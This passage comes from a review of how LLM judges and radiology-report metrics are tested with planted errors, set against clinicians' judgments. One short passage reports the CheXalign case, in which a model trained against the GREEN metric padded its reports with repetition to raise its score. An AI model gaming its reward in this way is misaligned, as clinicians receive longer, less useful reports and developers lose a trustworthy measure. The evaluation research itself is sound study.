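The prompt asked each model to quote the text it considered wrong. Zhang and Beheshti used these quotations to study the cases in which a model flagged both notes. On the largest set, the quotation from the faulty note matched the sentence with the error 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of the cases, averaged across models, the model quoted the sentence with the error from the faulty note and its corrected counterpart from the sound one. For example, a model might flag *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection in one note and *Haemophilus influenzae* in the other.

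Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant text but cannot judge it. This may overstate the models' ability to find it. The errors mostly concern diagnoses, treatments and causes of infection, and a model asked to quote a mistake will probably quote a sentence of that kind whether or not it has detected an error. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that prominent medical terms may account for some of the matches. Comparing the models with a rule that always quotes the main diagnosis would show how many.

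Because the sound notes are free of errors, not harmlessly reworded, specificity in this test does not measure the same thing as R.

### Faulty actions in a health-record system

Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs by AI agents in a simulated health-record system, some of them scripted. Each had passed the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of automatic rules. She made 416 faulty versions, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Another 60 versions contained a harmless edit. Six language models judged every version separately.

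The judges received different amounts of information. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer and gave an overall verdict, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, their paired discrimination was −0.01, close to the zero expected when a judge receives the same text for both versions. The table shows the results when the prompt asked them to check each step.

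| Information given to the judge | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With the full record, paired discrimination was 0.75 across all errors. The system's responses helped most, by letting a judge compare a laboratory value reported by the agent with the value in the record. Without them, even an error in the final answer was almost impossible to recognize. The agent's reasoning did not help and lowered detection of misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation made the wrong value look plausible.

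Sensitivity alone would have hidden the failure of the judges that saw only the final answer. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), the source of Ghafouri's method, tested judges on simulated customer support. One judge, which saw only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors in four categories where the errors left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct versions just as often, so these rates are not evidence of partial detection. Another judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of all the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones.

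The two best judges in Ghafouri's study, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, each had a paired discrimination of 0.81. Gemma flagged 85% of the faulty versions, so its both-correct rate must lie between 81% and 85%. A model of the same name and size reached only 10.2% on the clinical notes. The tasks explain much of the gap, because a judge with the full record can check an agent's actions against laboratory results, while a judge with only a clinical note has nothing to check the note against.

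MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data, did worse than the original Gemma here, with a paired discrimination of 0.73. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which are errors in the highest harm tier, while the other five judges caught all nine. Nine cases are too few to estimate its miss rate for such overdoses precisely (exact 95% interval 14% to 79%). On the clinical notes, MedGemma had done much better than Gemma. Medical training may help a judge recognize the right diagnosis but not notice that a dose doesn't fit the record.

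Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, with a paired discrimination of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a run with this kind of error safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the record but did not think the error mattered, so more information would probably not have changed the verdict.

The harmless edits are a weaker test than one would expect from how many there are, because they only reorder fields in a request or add a trailing zero to a number. A radiologist's rewording would change much more. Ghafouri says the edits made little difference to discrimination but does not report how often the judges flagged them.

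### How many warnings would be right

False alarms matter even more when faults are rarer than the 29% assumed above for radiology reports. The share of warnings that are right is

(faults × sensitivity) / (faults × sensitivity + sound cases × false alarm rate).

Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. These figures fit a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 2.6% (five of the 193 correct runs). The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 runs.

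| Share of runs with a fault | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| 5% | 425 | 247 | 63% |
| 68%, as in the test | 5,806 | 82 | 99% |

The same judge would look almost perfect on the test set, but in a hospital where 1% of runs are faulty, three out of four of its warnings would be false. Staff may then start to ignore them.

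A small test also leaves the false alarm rate uncertain, which matters most when faults are rare. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged none of 100 correct runs, but the exact 95% interval for its false alarm rate extends up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its warnings might be right.

The share of runs with faults depends on what a hospital has already filtered out. Ghafouri's rule-based checker found a problem in 25% of 1,260 unaltered agent runs, but in only 1.5% of the 587 that had passed the benchmark's grader. If those were the true fault rates, about 92% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct across all the runs, but only about a third would be correct among the runs that had passed. This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to detect as inserted ones, which may not be true.

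### Errors that leave nothing to point at

Judges often miss one kind of real fault, omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges of clinical notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. They cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on 495 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other either left out a fact from the consultation (293 pairs) or contained something added or altered (202 pairs). The judges compared each note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues also call their measure paired discrimination, but it is the share of pairs in which the faulty note gets the worse score, with half credit for ties. Chance is therefore 0.5, and doubling the figure and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale where chance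 is 0.

| Error | Faulty note scored worse (chance = 0.5) | Converted (chance = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Content added or altered | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.58 to 0.89 |
| Content omitted | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The results were no more useful when a judge assessed a single note. In one design, the judge was explicitly asked about missing information and flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

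Some of the omissions may not be faults. In 57 pairs, the removed fact still appeared in full elsewhere in the note, so a doctor who read the whole note would find it. The best of the eight designs scored 0.53 on these pairs, close to chance. These debatable cases do not explain its weak performance, though, because it reached only 0.69 when the note no longer contained the fact at all.

Fox and colleagues attribute the problem to the question the judge is asked. A judge can quote a wrong statement, but an omission leaves no text to examine. Two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did better, though both still missed most of the notes with omissions. One detected 24.6% of them and flagged 2.7% of the complete notes, while the other detected 36.9% and flagged 6.2%.

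In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) also found that narrower questions help. They work for Suki AI, which sells a scribe, and they studied notes with text in the wrong section, such as a treatment plan in the patient's history. When asked one broad question about misplaced text, the judges found every inserted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes, a difference of 0.30. Asking separately about each pair of sections raised the difference to 0.72. When both approaches had equally detailed prompts, the gain was smaller, between 0.19 and 0.26 on three models.

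An evaluator of radiology reports has the advantage of a reference that lists the findings a candidate should contain. It still has to check the candidate for each of them, which AlignScore apparently does not do. Zhang and Beheshti's pairs cannot reveal this weakness because all their errors replace correct content with wrong content. A both-correct rate for omissions alone would reveal the weakness, which an average over all errors could hide.

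### Three versions of each case

These studies suggest testing an evaluator on three versions of every case: the original, a harmless edit and a harmful edit. For the reference "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula", the harmless edit could change "3-cm" to "30-mm" and the harmful one could change it to "8-cm". The evaluator's verdicts on the three versions then show what kind of mistake it makes.

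| Original | Harmless edit | Harmful edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Cleared | Flagged | The evaluator recognizes the error |
| Cleared | Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to any change |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | It objects to something all three versions share |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | It misses the error or considers it harmless |

Two versions of a case are not enough to distinguish all of these evaluators, so the test needs the original, a harmful edit and a harmless edit. With only the original and the harmful edit, an evaluator that objects to any change looks perfect. With only the two edits, it looks the same as an evaluator that objects to every version, because each flags both edits. With three versions, the both-correct rate becomes an all-correct rate, which cannot exceed the lowest of the three accuracies. Coin flips would give three correct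 verdicts in 12.5% of cases.

For a metric that compares a candidate with a reference, only the two edited versions are informative, because the original is identical to the reference. Testing a judge that works without a reference requires all three versions.

The design has precedents. Johnson and Marasović describe CondaQA, a reading test in which each original passage comes with a paraphrase and two edits that change what the passage denies. Lu and colleagues also matched harmful and harmless edits in their training set, but did not report how often an evaluator judges both edits in a pair correctly. Ghafouri includes original, harmful and harmless versions, but has only 60 harmless edits for 193 originals.

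The original has to be sound, or a correct warning will count as a false alarm. Clinicians checked the 40 expert-written notes used by Gupta and colleagues and found unsupported statements in 32 of them and missing facts in all 40. Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy in each of 98 published reference notes, so they repaired the notes before inserting any errors. The harmful and harmless edits should also change about the same amount of text, and some of the harmful ones should be omissions.

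## Whether passing the test predicts agreement with clinicians

An evaluator could recognize every planted error and still misjudge reports written by AI models, because those reports tend to contain other kinds of errors.

Corbière and colleagues measured what share of the most urgent findings in a reference also appear in the candidate without a major error. The share was 90% for CT reports in which a language model had planted errors, but only 20% for reports that models had written from chest X-rays. Models that write reports also invent findings regardless of the image. Merlin, a model for CT scans, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 84% of the abdominal scans in one collection, and in 86% of those whose reference described a prostate. Another model, NV-Reason-CT, gave only 13 of the 1,852 sizes that the references stated for findings it had matched. A metric could detect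 every change from 3 cm to 8 cm and still miss omitted sizes, which are more common.

Planting errors is useful because a change in the score then has a clear cause, whereas it is hard to learn much about any one error from the score of a real draft. On reports with several errors, the count from RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues' own metric, had a Kendall's tau of 0.63 with the number of invented findings but 0.01 with the number of severity errors. Invented findings were far more common and would dominate any total, so the low correlation does not prove that RadMatch is insensitive to severity. Testing severity errors on their own would show whether it is.

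### Planted and real bugs in software

Software testers face the same problem when they plant small bugs, called mutants, in a program and count how many a set of tests catches. The count is useful only if tests that catch planted bugs also catch real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For 73% of the real bugs, they found linked mutants, meaning that tests able to catch the mutants would also catch the bug. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no link to mutants. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs.

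Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real bugs. Mutation scores correlated only weakly with real bug detection when they controlled for the size of the set. But the sets that caught the most mutants still found significantly more real bugs than random sets of the same size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs.

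For report metrics, harshness could have the same effect as size, because a metric that gives everything a low score penalizes planted and real errors alike. The 1% figure suggests that the type of planted error matters more than the number. Researchers could take a mistake from a real draft, such as the invented hysterectomy, and insert it alone into a correct report. The error would be realistic, and the cause of any drop in the score would still be clear.

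### Writing styles at six hospitals

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that combined planted errors with doctors' judgments. The team collected 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then planted a few errors in the rewrite. The team compared this faulty version with both the original report and the rewrite without planted errors. The errors should be the same in both comparisons, so a metric that ignores style should give both the same score.

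Six of the seven metrics gave significantly different scores at every hospital. The exception was a version of FineRadScore that used GPT-4 to count the lines needing correction. The two-word version of BLEU averaged 0.69 to 0.74 against the rewritten references, depending on the hospital, but 0.13 to 0.25 against the originals.

Two physicians counted the errors in the candidate reports. FineRadScore's Spearman correlation with their counts ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 across the hospitals with the original references, and from 0.52 to 0.78 with the rewritten ones. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Every other metric had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals, which means it tended to rank reports with more errors as better there. BLEU's was negative at all six, even with the rewritten references. With only 40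 reports per hospital, many of the smaller correlations could be due to chance, but BLEU's lowest, −0.48 in Australia, is unlikely to be.

BLEU's ranking may have depended more on the length of the reports than on their errors. In one example, a long report with six errors scored 0.42. In another, GPT-4 had expanded a one-sentence reference into a full report with one error, which scored 0.09. Reports with long references can contain more errors, but they also have more words that can match.

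### Three tests on CT reports

*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight metrics on chest CT reports in three ways. Seven appeared in earlier sections. The eighth, CRG, was developed for CT and checks which abnormalities from a fixed list each report mentions.

In the first test, a language model rephrased reports from seven report-writing models without changing their meaning, and the team measured how much each metric's score changed. In the second, the same language model inserted one, two or several errors in reference reports, and the team measured how far the score fell below that of an exact copy. For the third, clinical experts rated 175 generated reports, the 25 from each report-writing model on which the eight metrics disagreed most.

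| Metric | Change after rephrasing | Fall after one, two and several errors | Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | One of the two most stable | 0.08, 0.13, 0.61 | 0.70 |
| RadGraph-F1 | −42% to +69% | 0.09, 0.16, 0.40 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | −49% to −1% (range for all four text metrics) | About 0.02 with several errors | 0.26 to 0.35 (same range) |
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Same range as BERTScore | More than BERTScore, less than GREEN | Same range as BERTScore |
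| CRG | One of the two most stable | More than BERTScore, less than GREEN | Negative |

RaTEScore was at neither extreme on any of the three tests.

GREEN ranked at or near the top each time, which supports the idea that metrics that do well on planted errors also agree with experts. RadGraph-F1 had the second-highest agreement with experts and was highly sensitive to errors, but its scores also changed a great deal when reports were rephrased. CRG had the lowest agreement with experts, although its scores were among the least affected by rephrasing. It measures only whether a report mentions certain abnormalities, so its scores don't reflect the wording or most of the details that matter.

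The metrics' ranking on planted errors depends on the number of errors. With one or two errors, RadGraph-F1 fell slightly more than GREEN. GREEN can fall only slightly even when it counts the error. If a long report has 11 matched findings and one significant error, its formula gives 11/12, a fall of 0.08. BERTScore's fall of 0.02 is also larger than it looks. If Sharma and colleagues used the default settings for English, unrelated sentences score about 0.83, so 0.02 is about 12% of the usable range.

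Nobody independently checked the language model's edits, which mainly swapped left and right or reversed findings. The team rephrased generated reports but planted errors in reference reports, so the results of the first two tests are not directly comparable. Only two reviewers provided the expert ratings.

The correlations are also hard to generalize because the 175 reports were contested ones. A metric that often differs from the others will have unusually varied scores in such a sample, which can strengthen its correlation in either direction. This may have contributed to both GREEN's correlation of 0.70 and CRG's negative correlation.

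### Radiologists who did not know what was planted

MetricEval-BodyCT, which Corbière and colleagues released with RadMatch in 2026, is the source of the CT reports in which radiologists rated only 29% of the logged errors significant. It has 100 reference reports, half for the chest and half for the abdomen and pelvis, with three candidate reports each. Claude Opus 4.8 inserted the errors, all of which were meant to be significant, and two radiologists from a group of four read each candidate.

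| Planted errors | Candidates | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 84 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 100 | 4.2 |

The model planted 1,072 errors, and two radiologists read each candidate, so there were 2,144 chances to log a planted error. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, or 74% of that number. Most of these were probably the planted ones, since the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of candidates with no planted errors.

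The 29% of errors that the radiologists rated significant amount to 460. If all of these were planted, the radiologists noticed an error and considered it significant in about 21% of the 2,144 chances. Invented findings made up 57% of the logged errors, and the radiologists rated 71% of those insignificant, often because the added finding was benign.

Planting errors therefore controlled their number well but their significance poorly. The number of planted errors correlated with a radiologist's total count at a tau of 0.70, about the same as the 0.69 between two radiologists. For significant errors, the tau between the two radiologists' counts was only 0.40. The 400 pairs of Li and colleagues depend on the distinction between significant errors and harmless differences. Clinicians approved the pairs' labels, but radiologists who read the same pairs without seeing the labels might disagree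 with some of them.

RadMatch reached a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors, higher than the radiologists' agreement with each other. This is possible because each radiologist's count contains individual quirks. Suppose that each count has a correlation of q with a shared underlying judgment, and that the quirks are independent. The two radiologists then correlate at

q × q,

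while a metric that captured the shared judgment perfectly would correlate at q with each of them. If q × q is 0.40, q is 0.63. The formula applies to Pearson's r and only roughly to tau, but it suggests that RadMatch still has considerable room for improvement.

### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

Lu and colleagues argue that metrics that correlate strongly with human judgment often fail to separate significant errors from harmless variations. The table compares the average of discrimination accuracy (D) and robustness accuracy (R) in their study with the tau values that Corbière and colleagues report. RadEvalExpert contains 624 chest X-ray reports written by three models, and RadPref contains 200 candidates written by AI models. The tau values are based on total errors for ReXVal and on significant errors for the other datasets.

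| Metric | Average of D and R | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 24.0 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 28.5 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 47.5 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadFact | 68.0 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| CRIMSON | 77.8 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

GREEN nearly matches CRIMSON on ReXVal but is close to chance on the 400 pairs. ReXVal's candidates range from nearly correct to badly wrong, so a metric can rank them fairly well by counting differences, but the 400 pairs require it to separate clinically significant errors from harmless differences.

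The order of the metrics is nearly the same in every column, though, and on MetricEval-BodyCT it matches the order on the 400 pairs exactly, so passing the planted test seems to predict better agreement with radiologists. But the comparison covers only six metrics, ranging from simple word counting to large language models, and almost any sensible test would put those two extremes in the same order. Differences in how much text was changed also lowered the first three results on the 400 pairs.

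Passing the test predicts agreement with clinicians much less reliably among metrics that all use language models. Bologna and colleagues compared four of these metrics on two sets of expert judgments: error counts for generated chest X-ray reports from RadEvalExpert, and Zhao and colleagues' graded reports, which cover several kinds of scan. The last two columns show the absolute value of tau when GPT-4.1 mini ran every metric.

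| Metric | Average of D and R | Tau with error counts | Tau with grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.8 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| FineRadScore | 77.5 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RadFact | 68.0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| GREEN | 47.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

GREEN did worst of the four metrics on the planted test but agreed best with both sets of expert judgments. With two other language models, it also beat CRIMSON every time and lost to FineRadScore once.

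Part of the reason may be that CRIMSON and FineRadScore were designed for chest X-rays, but this cannot explain the results on the chest X-ray reports. How agreement is calculated also matters. Corbière and colleagues found that CRIMSON was slightly ahead of GREEN across all of RadEvalExpert. On the findings sections alone, using the benchmark's own method, GREEN was ahead, 0.28 to 0.23.

A metric's agreement with experts also depends on what the experts had to judge. When Bologna and colleagues used the number of errors that GREEN found instead of its score, tau with the experts' error counts rose from 0.33 to 0.56, but tau with their grades fell from 0.42 to 0.20.

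Bologna and colleagues also compared planted errors with real ones. The judges' counts correlated with the number of planted false findings at a tau of 0.87 to 0.91, and with the number of planted omissions at about 0.75. For the same two types of error in real drafts, their counts correlated with the experts' counts at only 0.52 to 0.59. Real errors may be harder to recognize, but the experts' counts are also less certain than the number of planted errors, so even a perfect judge would have a lower tau on real drafts.

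### Choosing a metric, training with it and using it in care

If a metric misses planted errors of a kind that the developer's model often makes, that can be enough to reject it, however well it correlates with radiologists' judgments. Passing the test is weaker evidence, so before choosing a metric, the developer should also compare its scores with experts' judgments of real drafts, preferably from similar models and in the hospital's writing style.

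That comparison should use several drafts for the same patient. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compared only such drafts. Some patients' scans are harder to describe, so a metric can correlate well across patients partly because it separates difficult cases from easy ones. That correlation is little help to a developer who wants to know which of two models writes the better report.

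Using a metric to train a report-writing model requires further evidence, because training can exploit flaws that neither kind of test covers. Corbière and colleagues cite CheXalign, a project in which training with GREEN as the judge produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. GREEN's formula may explain the repetition. If a report with four matched findings and one significant error repeats the four findings and GREEN counts them again, its score rises from 4/5 (0.80) to 8/9 (0.89).

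RadMatch counts only errors, so repetition does not improve a model's result, but a model trained to reduce its error count might learn to report fewer abnormalities. Corbière and colleagues compared CT models with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the model made significantly more serious errors than the fixed report. Developers would need experts to read the model's reports again after training, because the metric may no longer be reliable on them.

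The judges that Lu and colleagues trained on planted errors also need this kind of check. The study tested them only on planted errors, including in the Open-i set, so it is unclear how well they would evaluate real drafts.

Neither kind of evidence is enough to justify using a report-writing model in patient care. Bologna and colleagues advise against using automatic metrics to certify such systems. Metrics that need a reference report also cannot be used to check a new patient's draft until a radiologist has written one. Even then, the metric may count a real finding as an invented one because the radiologist's report omits it.

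Corbière and colleagues propose studying how much reading and editing time the drafts save radiologists. Such a study would also need to count the errors in the final reports, since radiologists could save time by overlooking mistakes in the drafts.
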